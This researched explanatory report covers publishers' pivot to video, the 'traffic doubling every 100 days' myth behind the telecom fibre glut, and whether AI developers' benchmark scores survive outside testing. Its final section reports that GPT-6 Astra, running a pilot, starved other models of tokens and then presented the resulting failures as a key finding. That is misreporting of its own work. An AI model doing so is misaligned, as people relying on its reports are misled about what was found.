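Ziff Davis, a digital media company, reportedly bought Mashable for $50 million in late 2017, two years after Mashable was valued at more than $300 million. Soon afterwards, Vice and BuzzFeed, which had both invested heavily in video, announced that they would miss their revenue targets. MTV News stayed open until May 2023, when its parent company closed it while laying off a quarter of the staff at several television networks, according to Hypebeast's *MTV News Shutters After 36 Years*.

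Digiday took the troubles of 2017 as a sign that the pivot was "unsustainable", for reasons that had little to do with whether people were watching. Video was expensive to make, and publishers struggled to earn money from the ads Facebook placed in the middle of their videos. A large audience on another company's platform doesn't fund a newsroom unless the platform shares enough of the revenue.

These outcomes do not prove that the publishers should have kept their writers. Nobody knows how Mashable would have done with two dozen more journalists, and MTV News closed six years after its pivot. Some video strategies worked. A BuzzFeed executive told Business Insider that the company had built "real businesses" on Facebook with lifestyle brands such as Tasty, its cooking channel, and said the faulty metrics were more of a problem for advertisers.

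### Was Facebook wrong about video, or early?

The five years in Mendelsohn's forecast ended in 2021, and Facebook still carries text. But many people now watch news online. In the Reuters Institute's 2016 survey, 24 percent of people across 26 countries said they watched online news video in a given week. Ten years later the figure was 77 percent across 48 markets, according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), and in 45 of those markets more people watched news online than on broadcast television.

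Some of that rise comes from the newer survey covering more of Asia, Africa and Latin America, where people watch the most. In Britain the share rose from 40 percent in 2021 to about 50 percent, far less than a tripling. The figures also count people, not minutes, so somebody who watches one clip a week counts the same as somebody who watches for hours.

Viewing has moved to other companies' platforms. The share of people who watch video on publishers' own sites and apps fell by 10 percentage points after 2021, to 23 percent. TikTok gained 7 points and Instagram 5 between 2023 and 2026, according to the Reuters Institute's *From broadcast news to streaming and platforms* (2026). Some of the videos on those two platforms come from news publishers, but the number can't be determined from the institute's survey.

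Americans' stated preferences, meanwhile, have hardly changed. Pew Research Center's *More Americans prefer to watch the news than read or listen* reported that in August 2025, 44 percent of adults preferred to watch the news and 37 percent preferred to read it. Among adults under 30, 45 percent preferred reading and 31 percent preferred watching. Most adults who preferred watching still chose television. About 15 percent of all adults preferred to watch on a digital device, and about 30 percent preferred to read on one.

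People can watch more news video without preferring it, because social media feeds play videos automatically. Most people who get news on TikTok and Instagram say they mainly see it while they are there for something else. The Reuters Institute concluded in 2016 that technology, platforms and publishers were driving the growth of news video more than demand was. That may still be true of TikTok and Instagram. Most people who get news on YouTube, however, say they go looking for it, and 23 percent of those who watch news videos there watch some longer than 20 minutes, which is hard to do by accident.

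In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Craig Robertson, who wrote the institute's 2026 chapter on video, said that much of the earlier pivot to video had rested on "faulty and misleading metrics" from the platforms, but that the demand "does seem to be there now". The YouTube figures support him. So Facebook was early in predicting how many people would watch news online, and wrong that text would disappear. Moving early was expensive for publishers, and much of the growth since then has gone to TikTok and Facebook's own Instagram.

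Publishers are investing in video again. Time, CNN and The New York Times all added vertical video, the phone-shaped format that TikTok made popular, to their own sites or apps in 2025, according to Digiday's *Publishers turn to vertical video to compete with creators*. Unlike in 2016, they own the sites and apps where the videos run, so they can measure the audience themselves and keep more of the ad money. But viewing on publishers' own sites has been falling.

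Publishers still use video mainly to make money. In a survey of 49 media companies for The Rebooting's *The State of Publisher Video Strategies*, 59 percent gave revenue as their main reason for using video, and 14 percent gave audience demand. Time charges 25 to 40 percent more for video ads than for standard display ads. But half of the surveyed publishers that used vertical video said it earned less than wide video, and none said it earned more.

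The numbers behind the new push also deserve some suspicion. CNN says that people who watch its videos spend far more time with it than people who don't, but that may be because its keenest users are the ones who watch. The Guardian saw signs of this in 2016, when people who used its app were much more likely to watch video than other visitors. Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, said that engagement was "far greater" with the new videos than with text alone, but declined to give figures. Media.net, an advertising technology company that helps make Time's videos and sells the ads that run with them, has published a survey in which 90 percent of American consumers were open to watching such clips on publishers' sites.

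## How did a claim about internet traffic mislead telecoms investors and officials?

From 1997 to 2000, telecoms executives, stock analysts and US officials repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The claim came from UUNET, which sold internet connections and carried traffic between cities. Traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, but from 1997 it roughly doubled each year. The US government published the claim after growth had slowed. More than a dozen companies built fibre-optic networks for the expected traffic, and many of them went bankrupt before it arrived.

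### From UUNET to the Commerce Department

UUNET belonged to WorldCom, a long-distance phone company. According to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*, a telecoms industry association later traced the claim to a WorldCom press release of February 1997. The same year Inktomi, which sold software for storing copies of popular web pages closer to readers, published a white paper that quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. Dreazen's *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (Wall Street Journal, September 2002) reports that O'Dell said "the capacity crunch is real" and estimated that network traffic was doubling every 100 days. Inktomi's software reduced the load on networks, so a capacity crunch was good for its sales too.

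The US Commerce Department repeated the figure in April 1998 in *The Emerging Digital Economy*, and later accounts differ on what it relied on. Dreazen wrote that WorldCom was the department's only source, while Laser Focus World described the Inktomi paper as based "in part" on WorldCom data. The department's report supports Dreazen on this figure. On page 2, Margherio, Henry and colleagues wrote, with no attribution in the text, that "Traffic on the Internet has been doubling every 100 days." On page 8 they called this an estimate by UUNET. Both endnotes cite only the paper by Inktomi, which was also a vendor, and the first adds that the paper took its data from UUNET.

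Margherio and colleagues had warned on page 2 of their report that reliable statistics were hard to find and that they were using company examples instead. News reports left out this warning. The Associated Press reported that traffic was doubling every 100 days, "the government said", and did not mention UUNET in that sentence. A month later, The Newtown Bee's *Internet Info for Real People* (1998) noted that quotations from the report had spread quickly and that the one about traffic had stuck.

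Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telecoms, then broadened the claim. He wrote in a 2000 book that "data traffic was doubling every 90 days" in 1999. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* quotes this as an example of a serious observer repeating the myth. Hundt's version covered all data traffic, including the private lines that companies leased for internal use, and it applied to a year when even internet traffic was growing far more slowly. In the autumn of 2000 James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months. He cited this as proof that the supply of fibre in the United States couldn't meet demand within the next few years.

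### What was doubling?

UUNET's engineers measured the capacity of their network by multiplying the speed of each line by its length, because even a very fast line is of little use if it is too short. In *The future of the Internet*, a talk at Stanford in May 2000, O'Dell (2000) said that capacity by this measure doubled "every four months or so". According to the rough transcript, the network grew from 38,000 units in mid-1998 to a little over 250,000 a year later, or one doubling every 4.4 months.

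In a November 2000 email, which Soo (2000) forwarded to a mailing list of network engineers in *pretty cool paper re "myth of Internet growth numbers"*, O'Dell explained that customers' traffic on UUNET was doubling once a year, but that the company had to double its capacity about every four months to handle it. Any computer might send data to any other, and the popular destinations changed constantly, so the network needed spare room on many routes at once.

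This explains why a network needs far more capacity than traffic. It doesn't explain why capacity should keep growing eightfold a year while traffic only doubles. Let *L* be the traffic, *d* the average distance it travels and *u* the share of capacity in use. Then

capacity = *L* × *d* / *u*.

If *L* doubles and capacity grows eightfold every year, *d*/*u* has to quadruple every year. UUNET was expanding into new cities and across oceans, so *d* could rise for a while. But after three years *d*/*u* would be 64 times higher, and since data can't travel much farther than round the world, nearly all of the network would have to be idle.

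In August 2010 Odlyzko asked network engineers on the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list what they remembered of the claim. He concluded in the thread, *off-topic* (Odlyzko, 2010), that O'Dell and John Sidgmore, another UUNET executive, had mostly been talking about capacity, and only about UUNET's. Sidgmore had told a 1998 conference that UUNET was gaining market share while the rest of the industry grew more slowly. When Bob Lucky, another industry insider, asked him there about traffic growth, Sidgmore answered about capacity, apparently without either man noticing.

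Some engineers thought Odlyzko was too hard on O'Dell. Jessica Yu, who had worked at UUNET, had heard O'Dell's presentations and understood him to mean UUNET's own traffic. In a message quoted by Min (2010), Yu wrote that each carrier could measure only its own network, and that O'Dell's published words were "network traffic", not "Internet traffic". In a later message, Yu (2010) called it unfair to assume that somebody had deliberately misled the public just because a prediction from limited data turned out wrong. Young (2010) disagreed about the data, writing that the largest carriers knew how much traffic they exchanged with each other and could make reasonable assumptions about the size of the internet.

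Yu is probably right that the original statement was about one network, but doubling every 100 days looks too fast for UUNET's traffic after 1996. Min remembered figures for the traffic UUNET exchanged with other networks, which grew 3.5 times, apparently per year, for about two years, a doubling every six or seven months. Odlyzko (2010) also heard that O'Dell remembered saying nine months, but knew of no document with that figure.

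UUNET's managers also made the broader claim, about usage of the whole Internet rather than the capacity of one network. In September 2000 the company's chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, told the Washington Post that "Internet usage has doubled every three months" over the previous five years. Two months later, UUNET's chief scientist said its traffic was doubling once a year.

Dreazen quoted people familiar with the situation as saying that UUNET routinely counted capacity as traffic. WorldCom conceded in 2002 that internet traffic had rarely, if ever, doubled every 100 days, but denied intentionally misleading anyone. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's early architects and by then a WorldCom executive, called the figure "an honest characterization" of the demand WorldCom was seeing from internet service providers. That defence is more convincing for O'Dell, who explained his units in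 public, than for Boyne.

### Odlyzko's arithmetic

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T's research laboratory, showed that anyone could have tested the claim with a little multiplication. Doubling every three months is four doublings a year, a factor of 16. From the end of 1994 to the end of 2000 that makes

16⁶ = 2²⁴ ≈ 17 million.

The National Science Foundation had paid for the main US internet backbone (the long-distance lines that join other networks together) until the end of 1994 and measured it well. It carried about 15 terabytes a month. Odlyzko multiplied this by 16 million to get 240 million terabytes a month. He then assumed, generously, that the world had 500 million internet users, which gives each of them 480 gigabytes a month. Since a month has about 2.6 million seconds and a byte has 8 bits, every user would have needed

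480 billion × 8 / 2.6 million ≈ 1.5 million bits per second,

day and night. That was enough for fairly good video. Most people had modems that ran at 28,000 bits per second at best, used them for less than an hour a day, and averaged about 5,000 bits per second while connected. Spread over 24 hours, that is about 200 bits per second, so the claim implied roughly 7,000 times the traffic of a typical home user.

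Odlyzko assumed that traffic doubled every three months, which is a little unfair to UUNET, whose figure was 100 days. Even at the 100-day rate, traffic would have grown by a factor of about 3.9 million in six years. Each user would have needed about 360,000 bits per second all day, which is 13 times the top speed of the modem.

He also tested whether the claim was true of the whole internet's capacity. At the end of 1994 the backbone had slightly more capacity than two lines of 45 megabits per second across the continent. Multiplying that capacity by 17 million would have required more than 600,000 lines of 2.5 gigabits per second, more than all existing fibre could carry.

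Officials could have done a smaller version of this check with the Commerce Department's own report. Margherio and colleagues wrote that the number of internet users rose from fewer than 40 million in 1996 to more than 100 million by the end of 1997, and that most home modems ran at 28,800 bits per second. Doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by about 12.6 in a year. If the number of users grew about 2.5 times, the average user would have had to generate about five times as much traffic as the year before. Traffic per user might grow that much in one year, but it couldn't do so every year on the same modems.

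### How fast traffic grew

In October 1998, six months after the government's report, Coffman and Odlyzko's *The size and growth rate of the Internet* gave a better estimate, that public internet traffic was growing about 100 percent a year. Much of their evidence was circumstantial because most carriers kept their traffic data secret, and Odlyzko used "doubling" loosely, for anything between 70 and 150 percent. J.P. Morgan and McKinsey, drawing partly on Coffman and Odlyzko's work, estimated close to 100 percent, and the consultancy RHK about 200 percent. Doubling every 100 days would have meant growth of more than 1,100 percent a year.

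The exception was 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought the public online. Traffic grew by about 1,000 percent a year in those years, according to Dreazen. If it grew tenfold in each of them and then doubled annually, it would have risen from 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to 96,000 by the end of 2002. That is close to Odlyzko's estimate for late 2002, reported by Laser Focus World, of an average of 300 gigabits per second, or about 100,000 terabytes a month. An RHK analyst's figure for North America was higher, at 500 gigabits per second, but still too low to support the claim.

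Believers in explosive growth could reply that full lines were holding traffic back and that new capacity would fill up. Jack Grubman, a Wall Street analyst, compared bandwidth to an attic in a 1998 report promoting Level 3 and wrote that "no matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used."

Odlyzko's data from SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, are a good test of this. In late 1998, SWITCH tripled the capacity of its badly congested link to the United States, from 8 to 24 megabits per second. Traffic grew faster for a short time, then returned to its usual growth rate. By the end of November 2000 the link's capacity was 310 megabits per second, about 39 times what it was before the upgrade two years earlier. Traffic from the United States to Switzerland grew at a steady 88 percent a year from May 1996 to February 2001, which multiplies it by about 3.5 in two years. Capacity grew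 by 165 percent a year over the same period, so the link became emptier.

SWITCH is a single academic network, but Odlyzko found similar growth at many other institutions. Shortages did sometimes limit growth. Engineers told him that traffic growth slowed so sharply in 1997 partly because manufacturers couldn't supply the equipment and local phone companies were slow to provide lines.

### Why the claim lasted

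After the National Science Foundation's backbone closed in 1995, nobody published comparable traffic data. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, says it took five years for accurate growth figures to emerge, because providers wouldn't release their data, if they had any.

Many engineers at big carriers already knew the claim was wrong. In Odlyzko's summary of the *off-topic* replies, people who had been in the business since the early 1990s remembered "rolling our eyes" at UUNET's figures. They could see how much traffic UUNET exchanged with their own networks, and they heard from suppliers about equipment deliveries. But they belonged to a small group and didn't want to criticise one of its members in front of outsiders. Some also found the claim useful in arguments over budgets, since expansion plans got little scrutiny when the internet seemed to be growing so fast.

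UUNET's competitors had a commercial reason to keep quiet too. Managers at Genuity, another large carrier, decided that if they contradicted the claim, people might suspect Genuity of losing market share. AT&T's internet service was telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year, while AT&T's researchers were publishing an estimate of twofold. After some customers asked about the difference, the service's managers called Odlyzko to a meeting at the end of 2000. He convinced them that the lower estimate was right, and was surprised that many seemed disappointed. AT&T's own internet traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so the lower estimate meant that its market share was doubling. But appearing to fall behind had helped the managers get money from head office.

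By October 2000, journalists no longer had that excuse. Odlyzko notes in *Internet growth myths* that Business Week that month repeated the claim that traffic was doubling every three months, two years after he and Coffman had published their estimate of traffic growth.

### The fibre glut

According to Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*, the number of miles of long-distance fibre grew about fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. New equipment that sent many colours of light down each fibre raised its capacity about 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

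The fourfold figure is consistent with internet traffic doubling every year, because in 1997 the internet used only a tenth of the long-distance bandwidth in the United States. Odlyzko's estimates of each share and its growth rate give the same total when compounded over four years.

| Use | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size after four years (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
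| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Private data lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

If the internet's share had doubled every 100 days instead, the total would have grown nearly 2,500-fold. Someone who believed the claim would have thought the industry was building only a fifth of the capacity it needed. Errors in growth rates compound, so one this large soon makes almost any investment look too small.

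The cost of the mistake is harder to establish. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported that companies had laid 100 million miles of fibre worldwide in two years, at a cost of $35 billion. Mark Bruneau, a Boston consultant, estimated that US phone companies had spent at least $70 billion more between 1997 and 2002 than the growth in traffic justified. FNUSA, a company promoting an internet phone network, relayed this estimate from The Boston Globe. The estimate depends on what Bruneau considered a rational level of spending.

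The low reported shares of fibre in use make the waste look worse than it was. Deseret News gave the share as 5 percent and Dreazen as 2.7 percent. Laser Focus World reported an estimate that only a tenth of fibres carried traffic, on only a tenth of their channels, or about 1 percent of what the fibres could have carried. Each figure has a different denominator, and none measures wasted money. Carriers spend far more on digging trenches and buying rights of way than on fibre, so it makes sense to lay plenty of spare strands while the trench is open and add the expensive transmission equipment later, as traffic grows.

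### How much of the crash does the claim explain?

Bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65 percent a year for two years, to about an eighth of their starting level, according to Dreazen. Global Crossing, 360networks, XO Communications and other carriers went bankrupt. Level 3 survived, but its shares lost more than 95 percent of their value.

Odlyzko blamed the crash on the assumption of very fast traffic growth, together with badly misallocated investment and naive beliefs about how quickly society would adopt new technology. By his own numbers, however, most of the glut in potential capacity came from a 100-fold improvement in equipment. Fibre miles grew fivefold and demand fourfold, so the new fibre would have roughly matched demand if each fibre's capacity had stayed the same. But carriers knew about the better equipment, and the traffic claim gave them a reason to think they would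 need all the extra capacity.

Others put more of the blame on the carriers or on government policy. Analysts quoted by Fordahl (2002), in *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame*, thought that new carriers had pursued growth at all costs. Some questioned whether there was a glut, since traffic was rapidly filling most routes between major cities. Kevin Werbach, a former communications official, told Dreazen that "nobody forced these companies to build so many redundant networks." Cleland (2002), in *Global Crossing's Bankruptcy*, told Congress that the government's competition and tax policies had encouraged uneconomic competition and unrealistic expectations.

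Werbach is right that even a correct forecast of total traffic doesn't justify a dozen companies each building a national network. But investors would have been less willing to fund the twelfth network if they had expected demand to grow only fourfold in four years. The claim probably made the boom bigger and longer, but it is unlikely to have caused the boom alone. Hundt, who had repeated the claim in his book, told Dreazen in 2002 that the markets had believed it "lock, stock and barrel" and that there was never enough traffic to justify all the networks.

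The claim also did some good. Engineers told Odlyzko that in the mid-1990s, while the figure was still accurate, it had pushed equipment makers and local phone companies to work faster. Odlyzko thought the myth had probably helped people see that the internet was unlike the old phone network, where traffic grew about 10 percent a year. But he pointed out that people could have learned the same thing from the true figure, a doubling every year. Phone companies were still selling capacity on undersea cables in 25-year contracts, even though a customer whose traffic doubled every year would need eight times as much capacity after three years.

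## Do AI developers' benchmark scores hold up when others test the models?

Developers' benchmark scores have usually held up when others have tested the models, but such tests are rare, and most published scores have been measured by only one organisation. Epoch AI, a research group that tests models and studies trends in AI, compared published scores for eight models with its own results and found no significant differences. The best-known mismatches date from 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI and Meta published scores that customers could not get from the models they were offered.

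Even a score that outsiders can reproduce may be a poor guide to useful work. In autumn 2026, Epoch tried leading models on tasks from its own staff's jobs, and none met the standard it sets for employees on any task.

### Eight models on one science test

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written to be hard even for people with doctorates. Epoch took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the developer's published score with its own. The models came out between 2023 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced all of them.

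| Model (developer) | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
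| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

The standard error measures how far Epoch's score might be from the true one by chance. For each model, Epoch divided the difference by the standard error to get

*z* = (published score − Epoch's score) / standard error.

None of the gaps is significant at the usual 5 percent level, which requires a *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96. For GPT-5, *z* is 1.2 / 2.2, or about 0.55. The largest values are 1 for Llama 4 Maverick and −1 for Mistral Large, and chance alone produces a gap at least that big about a third of the time.

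Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that the company had endorsed. That leaves seven vendor-reported scores. Six are higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across the seven is 1.1 points. The combined *z* is about 1.1, so the gap could easily be luck. Developers would also produce such a gap if they tried a few setups and published the best score.

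With a standard error of 3 points, the test detects exaggeration only when a published score is at least about 6 points too high, so a developer that added 4 points to its score would pass.

It is also more lenient than it looks. Most of the standard error seems to reflect luck in which questions are on the test. For a model that gets 73.2 percent of 198 questions right, the usual formula gives

√(0.732 × 0.268 / 198) ≈ 3.2 points,

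which is the error that Epoch lists for Opus 4.1. But Epoch and Anthropic used the same questions, so if those happened to suit Opus, they suited it both times. Two honest runs should therefore differ by less than the standard error suggests, and the 2.8-point gap for Llama 4 Maverick may be real. Even so, the inflation factor would be only 1.04.

Epoch acknowledges that it checked one model per developer on one benchmark, and that it would not have noticed any bias in its own methods. A multiple-choice test also gives developers few ways to raise a score through the evaluation setup. They could ask the model each question many times and submit its most common answer, but Epoch found no evidence that any had. Developers have many more ways to raise scores on benchmarks where a model works for hours with tools.

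### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

The largest known gap between a developer's score and an outside tester's involved FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems that Epoch created. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved more than 25 percent of them, when no other model had solved more than about 2 percent. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and found that it solved about 10 percent.

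Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better software around the model, allowed it more computing time per problem, or tested it on a different set of problems. OpenAI's figure came from an early version of the benchmark with 180 problems, and Epoch's came from a later version with 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs another benchmark and had tested o3 before its release, said the released o3 was a different model, tuned for use in products, and ran with less computing power.

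The change in problems can't fully explain the lower score. A score of 25 percent on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the later version included all 180, and the released o3 had solved the same 45 and none of the new ones, it would have scored 45 out of 290, or about 16 percent. So the released o3 probably did worse on problems that the December version had solved, because of differences in computing budget, software or the model itself.

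Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, disclosed at the announcement that the score came from aggressive computing settings, but most people remembered only the 25 percent. A customer who expected that score from the model on sale would have overestimated its performance by a factor of about 2.5.

The dispute was more heated because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published in January 2025, disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI also had the solutions, except those to a final set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know who was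 paying. Epoch was allowed to tell them that the sponsor was an AI company, and admitted that it should have been more open with them.

A developer that has a benchmark's answers could train its model on them, and the model could then score well from memory. Branford and Kraft (2026) point out in *The Benchmark Trap*, a critique of AI benchmarking, that OpenAI's promise not to do this was only verbal, and they argue that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the promise. Epoch's 10 percent score is mild evidence that it didn't, at least with the released model, because a model that had memorised the solutions would have scored much higher.

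The 50 withheld solutions allow a more direct check, because a model that has memorised the other answers should do much worse on those problems. But with only 50 problems, the score of a model that can solve 10 percent of them would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The check could therefore catch wholesale memorisation but not a slight advantage.

Epoch later audited FrontierMath and corrected errors in 42 percent of its problems, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's updates. Scores rose across the board, and the rankings stayed much the same. Both of o3's scores therefore probably understated its ability at maths, but the errors would hardly have misled a forecaster who used the benchmark only to rank models.

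By late 2026, the dispute over 25 or 10 percent was out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. If the true score is also high, the inflation must be small. For example, a true score of 90 percent would mean an inflation factor of 1.09.

### Meta's Llama 4 and the choice of model

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 and advertised that one of them, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, tuned for conversation, which differed from the model people could download. Meta's announcement mentioned this, but it was easy to miss. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

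The following January Yann LeCun, who had been Meta's chief AI scientist, went further in an interview quoted by Branford and Kraft. He said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Branford and Kraft treat this as an admission of manipulation. It is a strong statement from somebody in a position to know, but LeCun had left Meta by then, and it isn't an admission by the company.

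Choosing a different model for each benchmark raises a developer's reported scores even if every score is accurate. Suppose a developer has ten equally good variants of a model, and each variant's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of the ten will score about 3 points above their true level. If some variants are also tuned for particular benchmarks, the gain is larger, and no customer can get all the advertised scores from one model.

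The GPQA score Meta reported for Maverick was within 3 points of Epoch's, so an outsider who checked only GPQA would have found little wrong with Meta's figures. The LMArena ranking was more misleading because voters can favor a model for its chattier style even when its answers are no better informed.

Disputes about the evaluation setup continue. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, notes that OpenAI tested Astra with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next. MindStudio thinks this is fair if the products customers use work the same way, but objects that OpenAI's chart compares the result with older models tested without the adapter. The chart therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model rather than the adapter.

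### Most scores have only one source

Cases like o3 attract attention partly because somebody reran the test. To find out how often that happens, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (*Evaluation Cards*, 2026) assembled 101,955 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They counted pairs of one model and one benchmark, so GPT-5 on GPQA would be one pair.

Their June 2026 audit found 49,865 pairs, 98.2 percent of which had results from only one party, often not the developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1 percent of results on agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a task in many steps, 12.5 percent on general benchmarks and 0.8 percent on safety benchmarks. Much of the rest comes from leaderboards, whose operators test many models the same way. So people rarely check anyone else's results, including those of independent testers.

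Only 180 pairs, or about one in 280, had results from both the developer and an outsider. Agentic benchmarks would benefit most from a second test, because their scores depend heavily on the tools, time and number of attempts a model gets. Developers are also the only source of results more often for agentic benchmarks than for any other type.

Reuel and colleagues checked whether scores differed by more than 5 percent when more than one party had reported a result. They did in 7.2 percent of the pairs with several reporters, but in 94 of the 181 "multi-organization metric groups", or 51.9 percent.

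The denominators explain most of the difference. Some 900 pairs have more than one reporter, and 7.2 percent of 900 is about 65. But some of those pairs may have no comparable results. For example, one organisation might publish a model's accuracy on a whole maths benchmark while the other publishes only its accuracy in algebra. Such a pair seems to count among the 92.8 percent that didn't diverge. The 181 groups appear to contain only results for the same model, benchmark and metric from at least two organisations.

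The unit also changes from pairs to metrics, and a pair can have several metrics, so 94 groups can diverge when only about 65 pairs do. If the groups that agree are spread across pairs in the same way, the 181 groups come from about 125 pairs, and nobody could have compared the scores for the other 775 or so.

The 51.9 percent figure is more relevant to how often two testers agree. It doesn't mean that half of developers' scores are wrong, because the two organisations may both be outsiders and the rate doesn't show whose score was higher. The 5 percent threshold also doesn't account for chance, so it treats a gap on a 50-question test the same as a gap on a 5,000-question test. The 181 groups aren't a random sample either, because organisations mostly retest well-known models on popular benchmarks.

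The rate still contrasts with Epoch's result on GPQA, where none of the eight gaps reached 5 points. GPQA is unusually simple to run, and Epoch ran all its own tests the same way. Reuel and colleagues' groups include benchmarks that each organisation may have run with different prompts, tools and limits.

Readers usually can't tell whether a different setup explains a gap between a developer's score and an outsider's. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5 percent lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to rerun the test. The most common omissions were the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. For the 180 pairs with both a developer's result and an outsider's, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings and the outsiders' contained 16.6 percent of them.

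That comparison may be a little harsh on developers, because many of the outside results Reuel and colleagues collected came from testing software that logs its settings automatically, and a developer may have published settings somewhere their system didn't search. But an outsider's record with a sixth of the settings isn't much use either.

### Scores that developers publish for their rivals

A launch announcement usually compares the new model with competitors, and the developer chooses how to get the competitors' scores. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only 8 of the reports described rerunning the competing models under the same setup. In 22, the developers had copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. Eight included some evaluation by a third party.

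Developers sometimes have to copy a rival's reported score because they can't get access to its model. But copying combines the problems of o3 and ARC-AGI-3 in one table. If setup alone can move a score by several points, a 3-point lead over a copied score may come from the testing conditions rather than the models. Rerunning the rival's model is better, though a developer knows its own model well and may not work as hard to get good results from the rival's.

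Türkoğlu drew the sample at random from 64 eligible reports. These excluded closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as open-weight models without a paper, which are probably the worst documented. Two AI models coded the reports, a third settled disagreements, and a script checked that the passages they quoted were real. No person has checked the coding. The two models agreed fairly well on whether developers had rerun or copied scores, so the broad finding is probably sound, but a count of 8 could easily be 7 or 10.

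### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

If a model has seen a benchmark's problems during training, everyone who tests it will get the same inflated score, so rerunning the test can't reveal the inflation. This kind of contamination became a problem for SWE-bench Verified, which was the standard test of coding ability for about a year and a half.

The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes a set of tests based on the original programmers' fix. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024 by paying programmers to remove unfair problems. In February 2026 the company announced that it would stop relying on the benchmark because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

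Memorised problems raise a model's score, while faulty tests lower it and limit how high a model can score without memorisation. Near that limit, a model that has memorised the original fix can pass a faulty test that a better programmer would fail, so a higher score could reflect more memorisation instead of more skill.

OpenAI had an interest in the decision, since abandoning a benchmark is easier when rivals are doing well on it. But both faults make every developer's results less reliable, including OpenAI's.

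Branford and Kraft describe a suspicion among researchers that developers train on examples chosen to resemble SWE-bench closely, which has much the same effect as memorisation even if the model never saw the exact problems. They offer no direct evidence, but they cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and slightly under half had no published justification for treating the score as a measure of the ability in question.

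Epoch began publishing reviews of benchmark quality in October 2026 (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Later that month, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*) reported four new verdicts, one "Verified" and three "Flawed". Epoch didn't have enough information to reach a verdict on four other benchmarks. Epoch chose which benchmarks to review, so these numbers can't be generalized to all benchmarks.

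### Testing models on real jobs

In the autumn of 2026, Epoch tested whether AI could do its staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Staff graded the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100 percent on a task would mean that Epoch could safely hand that task over to the model.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead on their tasks, each averaging 65 percent. This result fits OpenAI's launch page, which had called Astra a leader in professional work.

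Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65 percent doesn't mean AI is 65 percent of the way to automating the work. A model can earn points on the easy parts of a task and fail the part that matters. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them so few tokens that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 was asked to design a chart in Epoch's style and given many examples, but it crammed in too much information. Models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement.

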